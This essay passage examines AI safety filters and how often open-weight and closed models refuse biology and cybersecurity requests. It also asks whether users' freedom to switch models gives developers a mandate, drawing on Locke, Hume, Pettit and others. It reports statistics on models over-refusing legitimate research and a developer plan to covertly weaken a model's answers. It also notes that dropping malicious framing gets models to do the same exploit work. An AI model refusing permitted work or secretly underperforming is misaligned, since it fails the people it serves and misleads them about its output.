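The choice of test matters most when comparing open-weight models with closed ones. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating software tools between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited its model, or the model's training data may have included public questions like these. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

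Some estimates also measure different things. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. People sometimes quote such figures as the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones have open weights.

*How far behind are open models?* describes two subtler problems with measuring the lag. The first model to reach a given score has often had a lucky run, and because testers usually run more closed models, closed models tend to benefit more from this luck. The second problem is that a measured lag describes only the past. The open-weight model DeepSeek R1 took 4.3 months to match a score that OpenAI's o1-preview had set in September 2024, but open-weight models may take a different amount of time to match today's closed models. In April 2026, Claude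 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed, and the institute pointed out that its four-month figure cannot predict when open-weight models will repeat them.

All these estimates exaggerate what someone loses by turning to an open-weight model after a closed model refuses a request. CAISI tested the leading closed models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, and ordinary users cannot buy those versions. The best open-weight models are roughly as good as last spring's closed models, which many scientists were happy to pay for at the time. The pharmacologist is choosing between a model of that level and what she gets when the filter blocks her request, which may be a weaker model's answer or nothing.

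### What open-weight models refuse

Refusal rates vary far more than ability does. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on SecureBio's 542 questions, asking each model every question ten times. A model should refuse 398 of the questions when an unverified member of the public asks them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of these and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the strictest open-weight model, refusing 47.1%, and GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%. The graders checked only whether a reply contained what the question asked for, not whether it was correct.

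Some newer open-weight models refuse more than half of the questions. When Reflection AI ran the same 398 questions in November, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam refused 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3%. The other ten models, including Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.3, refused 35.9% or less. These figures are not directly comparable with SecureBio's. GPT-OSS-120B scored 14 points higher in Reflection AI's run although its weights are fixed, so the difference must come from how the two teams ran and graded the test. Under SecureBio's method, Beam might refuse only about half of the questions.

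Users can get fewer refusals without choosing a weaker open-weight model. Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.2 led Reflection's tests of biological knowledge, and all three are among the ten models that refuse least. Beam shows that a developer can train an open-weight model to refuse more without losing much ability, at least as long as nobody alters the weights. Beam did better than Kimi K3 on both the virology and human-pathogen questions.

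In cybersecurity, whether an open-weight model refuses a request depends largely on how the user describes the task. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of technical work without the malicious framing. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either, and AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals were little hindrance. Open-weight models will therefore seldom refuse a security professional doing ordinary work.

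Open-weight models are also more predictable, because a downloaded model's refusals stay the same, while a closed model's can change. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading closed models in July, some weeks after their first run, and three had changed markedly. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the 398 questions to refusing 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter outside the model. The refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. A biologist who switched from Claude to Gemini in May because of refusals could have been refused again by July.

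### How many legitimate users need to leave

Most of the 52 models refused fewer than three of BioTIER's 144 harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's stricter models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 and Opus 4.7 about 31. A student or family doctor whose harmless question Claude refuses can therefore usually get an answer from another closed model, and rarely needs an open-weight one.

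These results probably understate how often Claude's users met refusals over the summer, because the models that Marshall and colleagues single out as the strictest came before Fable 5 and its much broader launch filter. But when that filter caught harmless questions, users could still turn to other closed models.

Specialists are in a different position, which the results for harmless questions don't show. The 398 questions include 149 on dual-use research that SecureBio would reserve for verified scientists, and BioTIER counts refusing these as correct. Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the 398, so it answered only about 20. Even if all 20 were dual-use questions, it refused at least 86% of that group. A virologist without trusted access would usually be refused, and those refusals would not lower the model's score for answering harmless questions.

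*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks closer to a specialist's daily work. It includes 61 routine tasks based on published research, most with data files for the agent to analyse. In one, the agent has to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a team developing an antivenom might. Another 46 tasks look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard that the agent can discover only by examining the data. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a closed model and the software that runs it as an agent.

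The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that both kinds of refusal have the same trigger. Wintermute and colleagues think the trigger is the tasks' wording. Routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the concealed hazards are in a file that a filter may not understand. Filters outside the model accounted for most refusals. With GPT-5.5, for instance, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

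The routine tasks are legitimate but not entirely harmless, and a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of them. *RefusalBench* (2026) tries to isolate the reason for a refusal by giving 19 models sets of three prompts that ask for the same work and differ only in the biological target and its risk classification. The paper leaves open whether strict filters mainly prevent serious harm or mainly hinder research.

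The two larger studies are consistent if a small group of people receives most of the unwelcome refusals. If one session in a thousand involves research like the routine tasks, and filters stop 40% of those sessions, the refusal rate across all users rises by only 0.04 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Few legitimate users need to leave closed models because of hazard rules, but those few may need to do so for much of their specialised work. All 16 combinations in BioSecBench-Refusal used closed models, so the study helps to explain why biologists might leave but doesn't measure how often open-weight models would refuse the same tasks. BioTIER suggests that they would refuse far less often.

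### Cost

Price is rarely an obstacle for anyone who uses a hosted service. AISI compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Other hosts may charge more or less.

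The savings are much smaller when compared with a cheap closed model. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model CAISI found that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro in both ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A user who only wants to spend less can often switch to a smaller model from the same closed developer, but that model may well have the same filters.

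Self-hosting costs far more to set up. CAISI ran both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented data-centre chips of Nvidia's H200 class or better. Memory is the main constraint. Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion to produce each word or part of a word. This saves computation, but the machine must still hold all of them in memory. At one byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes. An H200 holds 141, so the parameters alone fill most of four chips. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the requirement, usually with some loss of quality. Processing long documents takes additional memory.

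GPT-OSS-120B would need about 60 gigabytes of memory at half a byte per parameter, which fits on a single data-centre chip. However, it is one of the three open-weight models that refused most in Reflection's test. A small laboratory that must keep its data on its own premises and cannot afford a rack of chips may therefore end up with a model that is weaker and refuses more often than those its better-funded competitors run. The laboratory could rent hardware by the hour instead, but it would then have to trust the company that owns the machines.

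### Permission and knowledge

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and many organisations do not allow their staff to use them. In early 2025, for example, the Australian government ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. Such rules can reflect worries that data will reach China and that the model itself is untrustworthy. Self-hosting addresses the worry about data. CAISI, which is part of the US government, downloaded the weights and ran the models on servers it controlled instead of using the developers' services. But self-hosting does not address distrust of the model itself, and a rule against models from a particular country applies wherever they run.

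People barred from using Chinese models can still use open-weight models from elsewhere, though they lose some capability. On SecureBio's hardest questions about biological research, Kimi K3 scored 47.9% and Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4%, while Beam and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra both scored about 38%. Beam refuses most of the dual-use questions in BioTIER, but Nemotron is among the more permissive models. An American biologist whose employer forbids Chinese models can therefore use Nemotron, which is perhaps a fifth less likely than Kimi K3 to get a hard question right.

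Rules about who may use a model can also count against closed models. The June export order and the limits on trusted access both shut out the pharmacologist in Lagos, but neither applied to open-weight models.

Even when an organisation would approve a new model, approval takes time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports Delangue's argument that open models help defenders to stop attacks on a large scale. Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, considers that claim overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. In Papadatos's example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Papadatos was arguing against the release of dangerous capabilities, but the same difference in speed affects how easily each side can switch models. A hospital has to satisfy its lawyers, its security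 team and perhaps its insurer before anyone there may paste patient data into an unfamiliar model, while a criminal can switch the same afternoon.

A refused user also has to know which other models to try. In discussing misuse, Marshall and colleagues observe that finding a more permissive model takes no technical skill beyond knowing which models exist. The same is true for legitimate users, but many of them may not know which models exist. Hugging Face knew of alternatives because its business is distributing open-weight models. A hospital toxicologist may have heard only of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and may take a refusal from one of them to mean that AI cannot help with her question.

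A user who knows a model's name must still judge whether to rely on it. If she goes by the developer's published results, she may overrate it by several months of progress, as the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed. BioTIER's low refusal rates don't show that the answers are reliable either, since a confident wrong answer counts as an answer, not a refusal. An expert can often spot the mistake, but someone working at the edge of her field may not, and a refusal could be better for her.

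### Leaving over refusals and leaving over price

Growth in the use of open-weight models is weak evidence that hazard rules drive people away, because low prices, privacy and control also attract users who have never had a request refused. Stronger evidence would show that users would have stayed if the closed model had answered them at the same price. Hugging Face's switch in July is an unusually clear case because cost does not seem to have been a factor.

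Switching over price should affect usage data differently from switching over refusals. Customers who want to save money move routine work in bulk, where the savings are largest. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a month like those in AISI's comparison would save about $90,000 a month by moving from Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2. Someone who switches over refusals may move only the blocked questions and keep her subscription. If the pharmacologist sends 20 questions a month to an open-weight model, total usage hardly changes. Market shares measured by volume could therefore shift a great deal even if nobody left over refusals, or stay flat while most refused specialists take their blocked work elsewhere. Developers and hosts could learn more about the effect of refusals by tracking users who switch within minutes of one, especially people in security and the life sciences.

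Refusals and price can also work together. In the earlier bargaining example, w was the value to a user of an answer from the closed model and a was the value of her best alternative after the trouble of switching. Count both after paying for the answer, and let r be the share of her requests that the closed model refuses. If she can easily use two models, she will keep the closed one for whatever it answers and take the rest elsewhere. If using two is too much bother, she will move all her work once a is greater than (1 − r) × w, which is the same as

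r > 1 − a/w.

Suppose an open-weight model is worth 85% as much to a user as the closed one. She will leave completely if the closed model refuses more than 15% of her requests. Few general users come near that figure, since Fable 5's filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions even at launch, but a biologist who faces GPT-5.5's 44% refusal rate on routine research tasks is far above it. If open-weight models become cheaper or better, so that they are worth 97% as much as the closed model, the threshold falls to 3%. Some general users would then also leave over a refusal rate they had previously tolerated, and they might truthfully give either refusals or price as the reason.

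## Whether freedom to leave gives a developer authority

A user may stay with a closed model because she thinks its hazard rule is sensible, or only because no other model writes code as well. Anyone who wants to infer from her staying that the developer has a right to make the rule needs that difference not to matter. The blog essay *Exit, Voice, and Legitimacy* (2011) finds this style of argument mostly among libertarians, who are often comfortable with private forms of government because people who dislike one can leave. Applied to hazard rules, the argument has four premises:

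1. Users can leave a closed developer at reasonable cost.
2. Users who could leave but stay accept the developer's hazard rule.
3. By accepting the rule, they authorise the developer to make it.
4. The developer needs nobody else's authorisation.

If all four are true, the developer has its mandate. The terms of OpenAI's biology programme rely on a similar inference when they treat continued use as acceptance.

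The premise that users can easily leave is true of most of them. Someone with an ordinary question usually knows of another cheap, capable model that she is allowed to use and that will answer it. A hospital toxicologist whose employer has approved only one model has no such alternative, so the argument fails for her. A defender could reply that she is an exception and that her complaint is against the hospital. The other premises are more doubtful, because they can fail even for people who could easily leave.

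### Tacit consent and Hume's ship

The idea that staying amounts to consent is usually traced to John Locke. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Few people swear allegiance to a government, so he counted anyone who enjoys some part of its territory as consenting tacitly, even by taking a week's lodging or travelling on its roads. In his view, tacit consent obliges a visitor to obey only while that enjoyment lasts, and does not make the visitor a member of the society. He compared the visitor to someone who stays with a family for a while and must follow the rules of the house, but does not become the householder's subject.

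David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), made two objections to the idea that people consent to a government by staying under it. First, a person can consent only if she thinks the matter depends on her choice, and people born under a government generally believe they owe it obedience whether they agree or not. Second, staying doesn't show consent when a person has no real chance of leaving. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man accepts the captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even if he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

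Most modern philosophers agree with Hume. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, accepts that residence could not count as consent without a right to leave, but denies that this right is enough, because emigration brings hardships that no government subsidy can remove and people have a moral right to stay where they live.

Hume's passenger was carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea, whereas most users of a closed model chose to open an account and can easily switch to another model. They also have no moral right to keep using Claude comparable to a citizen's right to remain in her own country. A state that tells a dissenter to obey or leave assumes that it may set conditions on her living in her own home, which is what it has to prove. Anthropic does not assume what it has to prove when it sets conditions on the use of a model it owns. The argument that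 staying implies consent therefore works better for a company than for a government, at least where the company's own service is concerned.

Some users do resemble the sleeping passenger. An employer may choose the model and accept the terms, and an employee then finds the filter in place when she starts work. A developer can also change the rule later. Customers who signed up for Fable 5 at its launch in June found a stricter cyber filter when the model returned on 1 July.

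Switching from one closed model to another may not count as leaving. Sharp imagines that Canada justly annexes the United States and then forbids emigration. Canadians can now move around a much larger territory, but in one respect the ban seems as bad as it would have been in the smaller Canada, because they still cannot leave the state that rules them. A virologist who can choose only among closed models with similar filters has a milder version of this problem. She can leave any one company, but the others apply much the same rule. If she has a real exit, it is mainly because open-weight models exist.

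### What staying shows

Silence can be a form of consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a company chairman who tells the board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed. They know that the chairman is asking for their consent, they have a chance to object, and they can do so easily and without serious harm. Sharp takes from Simmons the general standard that people must consent knowingly and voluntarily, in a clear choice situation and with adequate information, and that the consequences of refusing must not be "extremely detrimental".

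Opening an account comes closer to this standard than living in a country does, because the user ticks a box and so gives express rather than tacit consent. But she agrees to terms for using the service, usually before she has encountered the filter. When the developer changes the filter later, it doesn't ask users whether they object. Hume's point about choice applies here too, since few people who let a subscription renew think they are deciding whether to accept the developer's rules on virology.

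Consent also requires adequate information, and a developer has reason to withhold some of it. The developer can announce that its filter covers toxicology, but a full account of which requests the filter blocks would help people get round it. This secrecy need not invalidate consent. Volunteers in a drug trial can validly agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because they know what the researchers are hiding and why. By the same reasoning, a user can consent to a filter whose exact threshold is secret, provided that the developer tells her when the filter has blocked something.

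Anthropic's original plan to covertly limit Fable 5's help with rival AI systems is a harder case. The company had disclosed the plan in the model's documentation, so a careful reader was in roughly the volunteer's position. But most users do not read such documents, and a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or the company had held it back, so she could not judge whether to take the question elsewhere. Hidden refusals weaken the argument from staying more than strict ones do, because people can at least see a strict rule and leave over it.

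Even a fully informed user buys the rule and the model together. With w as the value to her of the closed model without the rule, a again as that of her best alternative, and d as what the rule costs her, she stays as long as w − d is greater than a. Her staying therefore shows only that

d < w − a.

If w is 100 and a is 60, she will put up with any rule whose burden on her is less than 40, including one she considers indefensible. If better open-weight models raise a to 97 and she still stays, the burden must be less than 3. Her staying therefore becomes better evidence that the rule burdens her little as open-weight models improve, but that isn't evidence that she approves of it. Most subscribers rarely encounter the filters, so they can stay without forming any view of the rule.

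The argument also overlooks partial exit. An engineer who sends only her refused questions to GLM-5.3 is still a Claude customer, but she has already switched models for the requests that the rule covers. Counting her subscription as acceptance would treat her as agreeing with a rule she rejects.

Departures also inflate the apparent support for a rule. Suppose a model has 1,000 users, and all but ten, who are virologists, support its biology filter. If the ten leave, support rises from 99% to 100%, although the filter has not changed and nobody has changed their mind. When leaving is easy, agreement among the remaining users is partly a result of objectors having left, so a developer cannot use it as independent evidence that the rule is acceptable.

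Even if a user accepts the rule knowingly and with good alternatives, her acceptance does not authorise the developer to make rules for anyone else. She can give up her own claim to an answer, but she cannot give up a stranger's claim to the research or accept a risk of infection on a stranger's behalf. Like the agreement of Locke's house guest, hers covers only her own conduct, and only while she remains there.

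### Exit legitimacy

Exit might contribute to a developer's legitimacy without amounting to full consent. The legal scholar Daniel Francis gives the most direct account of how it could. In *Exit Legitimacy* (2017), he uses the title phrase for the contribution that rights of exit make to the legitimacy of a legal order, and he explains that contribution in two ways.

On what he calls the thin account, exit rights improve consent in practice by making it more genuine, easier to ascertain and more closely tied to particular acts of government. Most AI users have good alternatives, which makes their consent more genuine than a citizen's. Their consent is not much easier to ascertain, because of the bundling and the partial departures. Exit may do more to tie consent to particular acts. Ticking a box at sign-up doesn't show consent to a filter that the company introduces a year later, but users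 can leave on any day, so a wave of departures in the week after a filter changed would be fairly specific evidence that users objected to the change. However, only the developer is likely to see those departures, and it would have to distinguish them from departures over price.

Sharp would probably resist the whole approach. Some defenders of tacit consent say that a right to leave makes citizenship at least partly voluntary. Sharp answers that insufficiently voluntary consent is still invalid, and that invalid consent lacks the moral force of valid consent. This seems right about a duty to obey, which a person either has or lacks, but less convincing about legitimacy in a looser sense. Most people would think worse of a landlord who made it hard for tenants to leave than of one who did not, even if no tenant had properly consented to the house rules.

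Francis's thick account holds that exit rights are themselves an instance of a value he calls political autonomy, and it does not depend on consent. A natural reading is that people who can choose which political order to live under have some part in directing their own political lives, regardless of what others can infer from their staying or leaving. For AI users, this value is real but modest. The pharmacologist with the venom question is freer if she can choose between Anthropic's filter and a model without one than if every model applied the same rule. She gains control over which rule applies to her questions, but not over what Anthropic's rule says.

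Francis thinks exit legitimacy matters most for international orders and institutions, because they often lack the elections and traditions that help to legitimate national governments. AI developers lack them too, which makes the idea attractive to their defenders, but a user who closes her account removes only herself from a developer's rules. The members of an international organisation are mostly states, and a state that withdraws from a treaty takes its whole population out of the treaty's rules, including people who never thought about the matter.

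Francis replies to four objections and concludes that none defeats the account, though each helps to show how a legal order could make its exit rights count for more. A practical difficulty is that leaving can get harder with time. Lord (2023), in *Exit as legitimacy?*, argues that member states' right to leave can be part of the European Union's legitimacy, and asks when leaving becomes too difficult for the right to contribute anything. Brexit showed how much practical limits and the obligations built up during membership constrain a departing state. A company that has spent two years building its software around one model faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. It was free to go elsewhere at the start and may still be formally free to leave, but each new tool that depends on the model makes its decision to stay weaker evidence of consent.

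Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, treats exit as a supplement to public deliberation, not a replacement for it. He belongs to a school of liberals who think that a legal order must be justifiable to the citizens who live under it, and who usually look to public deliberation to achieve this. He argues that citizens who can leave a legal order they consider unjustifiable, for example by moving from one state of a federation to another, put pressure on it to change its laws, sometimes more effectively than deliberation does. Closed developers offer their users very little deliberation for exit to supplement, since no user can require them to answer an objection.

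### Escape from power and control over it

Another defence of exit rests on what it protects people from, not on consent. In the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), the great political evil is domination. Philip Pettit, its leading modern theorist, defines domination as one person's capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will" in another's choices. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

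Refusing to help someone is usually not interference, but Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) counts it as interference when a pharmacist refuses, for no good reason, to sell someone a medicine she urgently needs. The example fits the mandate problem well. The pharmacist's power is alarming partly because the need is urgent and partly because we suppose no other pharmacy is open. If three others were open on the same street, the refusal would be an annoyance.

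Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, builds a political programme on that observation. He quotes Adam Smith's point that a tradesman who lives off a hundred or a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to all of them but not absolutely dependent on any one. Taylor also reworks another of Pettit's examples, in which a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells the friend not to return it without a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over at once, the friend interferes with the man but does not dominate him, because the friend is following his instructions. Pettit concludes that power is harmless when it tracks the interests that people have declared, which requires them to have a voice. Taylor replies that if the man could choose among many key-keepers and dismiss any of them, he would hardly need to give instructions, because the keepers who served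 him badly would lose his business.

A hazard rule is only partly like the friend with the key. Many users, if asked, would tell a developer to refuse everyone, including them, instructions for a nerve agent. They might not agree to a safety margin wide enough to stop an antivenom project. Since nobody has asked them, the rule matches their interests only as far as the developer guesses correctly, and on Taylor's view their freedom to leave has to be the check on bad guesses.

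Taylor sets three conditions for exit to be fully effective: the law must allow people to leave, they must have the means to do so, and their leaving must harm whoever might abuse power. Users of closed models generally meet the first two. The third is mostly unmet for hazard rules, because the developer loses little when a user takes only her refused questions elsewhere. Exit therefore protects the user who leaves from the developer's mistakes but gives the developer little reason to correct them.

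Easier exit may also make some people worse off. Taylor expects that as leaving gets easier, the security of the most vulnerable first falls and later rises. At first only the advantaged can leave, and those who stay lose the benefit of their complaints. Later, the vulnerable can also leave, or credibly threaten to. Taylor proposes giving them the means to leave, such as better information or money for moving. Hosted open-weight models are so cheap that money rarely stops a refused user from switching, so most of those who still can't leave need information or an employer's permission.

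Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, similarly argues from democratic theory that being able to leave can be an effective form of power that takes little effort to use, particularly for people who have no voice. Most users whose requests are refused fit that description fairly well. According to Taylor, however, Warren applies this to organisations such as political parties and doubts that moving house does much to limit domination by a state. Switching parties also achieves less when the parties collude. Closed developers can produce the same result without colluding, because similar fears can lead them to adopt similar filters.

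Many republicans answer that being free to leave someone's power does not give a person control over it. A servant who can change masters every year is better off than one who cannot, but she is still subject to a master. Pettit holds that a state avoids dominating its citizens when they share equally in control of its direction, and he rejects the idea that freedom to emigrate could also prevent domination. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh argues similarly that workers need a right to contest decisions inside the firm without having to resign, because leaving a job involves a search, a gap in income and the risk of poverty.

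How much this objection matters depends on why people want a say. A reader commenting under *Exit, Voice, and Legitimacy* pointed out that some people value voice for its own sake, while others value it only as a way to get things changed and lose nothing if leaving works just as well. The pharmacologist is surely in the second group, since she wants an answer about a peptide rather than a role in setting Anthropic's policy. Hsieh's worry about what people give up by leaving also applies only weakly to her, because switching models for one question is far less disruptive than losing a job. Taylor's argument is therefore stronger for her own questions, because a good alternative removes most of what was objectionable about the developer's power over her.

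The republican objection regains its force when people cannot escape the power in question. The same blog essay concludes that domination is both captivity and voicelessness. A refused user who can leave is no longer captive. But a hazard rule also determines how much danger and research delay everyone else will live with, and she still has no say in that after she leaves.

### People who never chose the product

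Hirschman observed that complete exit is sometimes impossible. Economists call a good public if everyone in a community receives it whether or not they pay, as with clean air or national defence, and public evils likewise affect everyone. A parent can take her child out of a state school, but the family will still live among people educated in state schools. In Hirschman's terms, she has stopped helping to produce the public good but cannot stop consuming it. He thought this gave people who care about the outcome a reason to stay and argue, or to keep arguing from outside after they left.

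Protection from an engineered pandemic is a public good. A user who switches from Claude to Kimi K3 is no longer subject to Anthropic's biology filter, but she is still exposed to any outbreak the filter fails to stop. She also still benefits from whatever protection the filter provides by refusing other people's requests. The same is true of her neighbour, who has never used an AI model.

Freedom to leave also favors people who think a hazard rule is too strict, because they can find a model that refuses less. It does nothing for people who think the rule is too lax. Someone who believes Anthropic should never have released Fable 5 can cancel her subscription, but this will not reduce her chance of dying in an attack that the model made easier. If developers treated freedom to leave as the test of whether their rules were acceptable, they would hear only from people who wanted fewer restrictions.

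The premise that a developer needs nobody's authorisation except its users' is therefore the weakest of the four. Two people can agree on how to share a risk to themselves, but their agreement does not make it acceptable to impose a risk on a third person. It is less clear whether that third person has a right to a say in the rule or only a right to have the developer take proper care.

The closest philosophical debate is about national borders. Arash Abizadeh argues that a state must justify its coercion democratically to everyone it coerces. Because border laws threaten both foreigners and citizens with force, he concludes that foreigners should take part in making them. David Miller objects that border laws only prevent people from doing one particular thing, which he does not consider coercion. On his view, a Scottish landowner who hires armed guards to keep tourists off his island does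 not undermine their autonomy, because they have plenty of other places to go. Abizadeh answers that a law against murder also forbids only one thing, yet everyone agrees that it is coercive and needs justifying. He adds that a happy servant is subject to coercion if her enlightened master would have her beaten for trying to leave, even though he gives her many good options and she has no wish to go.

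James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, sides with Abizadeh in this exchange but thinks he exaggerates how far coercion reaches. James can cycle past the maximum security prison in his town without coming under the power of its guards. Similarly, border laws coerce only people who take steps towards crossing the border. James argues that a state owes democratic participation only to people who are under its coercive power indefinitely and did not autonomously choose to be. For a tourist from a rich democracy, agreeing to the rules on arrival is enough, because she chose to come and will soon go home.

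On all three views, a closed developer owes its users little. They resemble James's tourist, and the developer uses no force against them. Its filter withholds an answer but does not stop anyone from getting it elsewhere, so it restricts people less than Miller's landowner does. The US export order of June 2026 was different because it had the force of law and was aimed at the sort of outsiders Abizadeh has in mind, people who were affected by American rules but had no vote in America.

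The bystander did not choose to be exposed to the risk of a pandemic, and her exposure has no end date, so she has both of the features that James considers decisive. But nobody is coercing her. If only coercion requires democratic justification, she has no claim to a say, while a foreigner whom a border guard turns away from a beach holiday may have some claim to a justification. This is odd, because the bystander has much more at stake.

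Warren begins from a wider principle, that democracy means including the people a collective decision may affect. This covers the bystander, and it covers a patient whose treatment depends on research that a filter blocks. Taken literally, the principle includes too many people. A drug company's decision to close a factory may affect millions, and hardly anyone thinks they should all vote on it. A reasonable way to narrow the principle is to ask how serious the effect is and whether the person can avoid it. By both measures, people who might die in an attack or for lack of a treatment have the strongest claim to a say in hazard rules, and many of them have never had an account with the developer.

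A defender of the developers may answer that a refusal harms none of these people and, if anything, protects them, and that nobody needs permission to protect a stranger. This would be a good answer if the developer only refused requests, but it also decides to release a model with dangerous abilities and how strictly to filter it. A looser filter raises the bystander's risk from an attack, while a stricter one may delay a drug she will need. The developer has to justify all of these decisions to her, including how it balanced the two risks without her involvement.

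### The kind of legitimacy that exit supports

James borrows the philosopher Allen Buchanan's distinction between political legitimacy and political authority. A government has political legitimacy if it is morally justified in holding political power, which Buchanan defines as a monopoly on making and enforcing laws. It has political authority if people also have a duty to obey it, so a government can be legitimate without having authority.

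A developer whose users can easily leave has no monopoly, so for those users its hazard rule is not much like a law. Their freedom to leave reduces the range of decisions that need a mandate, but it does not supply the mandate the developer lacks. If "legitimate" means only that the developer may refuse to help without wronging the person it refuses, then good alternatives greatly strengthen the case for legitimacy, because a refusal does not settle the matter for everyone, as it would if the developer were the only seller.

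Freedom to leave supports a developer's authority only to the extent that users have good alternatives, and these vary with the task. A user who is refused an explanation of a suspicious file can get one elsewhere today. But open-weight models are still well behind on the hardest cybersecurity work, so closed developers largely decide who can do it through their refusals, and will do so until an open-weight model catches up. During those months, the permission to refuse gives them the same power that made their lack of a mandate troubling.

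Freedom to leave gives much weaker support to the claim that users have a duty to comply. Anyone who bases a rule's authority on people's freedom to leave cannot consistently condemn them for leaving. When Claude turned down the chikungunya project and the group took it to another model, the group broke no obligation to Anthropic. If the group did wrong, it was because of what the work might do to other people, and it would have been just as wrong if Claude had agreed to help. Freedom to leave could support a duty like that of Locke's house guest, which would bind a user only while she is on the service. During that time, she should not lie about her employer to get trusted access, and the ease of asking elsewhere makes such a lie harder to excuse.

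Customers' freedom to leave does not support a developer's claim to decide for the world how much risk to run and how much research to give up. People who leave have not agreed to that decision, and even those who stay have agreed only to something narrower. If the rules do prevent catastrophes, that success might provide another basis for the claim, but consent will not, however good the alternatives become. Even if every customer had read and signed the filter's full specification, the company would have a mandate only from its customers, for a rule whose gravest consequences could fall on everyone else.

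## Who governs users after they leave, and who can close the exit

When the pharmacologist takes her venom question from Claude to an open-weight model, Anthropic's filter no longer applies, but someone else's may. Whose rules apply depends on how she runs the model, though her country's laws apply either way.

| Where she takes the question | Whose restrictions she meets | Who can cut her off |
|---|---|---|
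| Another closed model | Its developer's | The developer or its government |
| An open-weight model on its developer's service | The developer's, including any that its government requires | The developer or its government |
| An open-weight model on another host | The host's, plus the refusals the developer trained into the model | The host, though she can look for another |
| An unmodified model she hosts herself | The refusals the developer trained into the model | Nobody, if she owns the machines |
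| A model she hosts and has retrained | Mostly her own | Nobody, if she owns the machines |

Only someone who hosts and retrains a model comes close to having no rule-maker. Most people who leave probably end up under a host's rules, because hosted services are much cheaper to start with. Even when a model is self-hosted, its developer's choices affect how readily it answers questions about toxins and, if the developer is Chinese, about the Chinese government.

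### Political censorship in Chinese models

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public, and the internet regulator checks that they comply. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu looked for the effect of such rules by asking four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Many concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that China's censors suppress, while 30 were less sensitive. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

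When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM (an ancestor of today's GLM models) 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the American models on this measure.

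Training on censored Chinese text does not fully explain why Chinese models refuse more than American ones. If it did, the Chinese models should answer much more freely in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Poor engineering does not explain the gap either, because the gap narrowed sharply on the 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation causes the refusals. ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least of the four, but its academic origins might also account for that.

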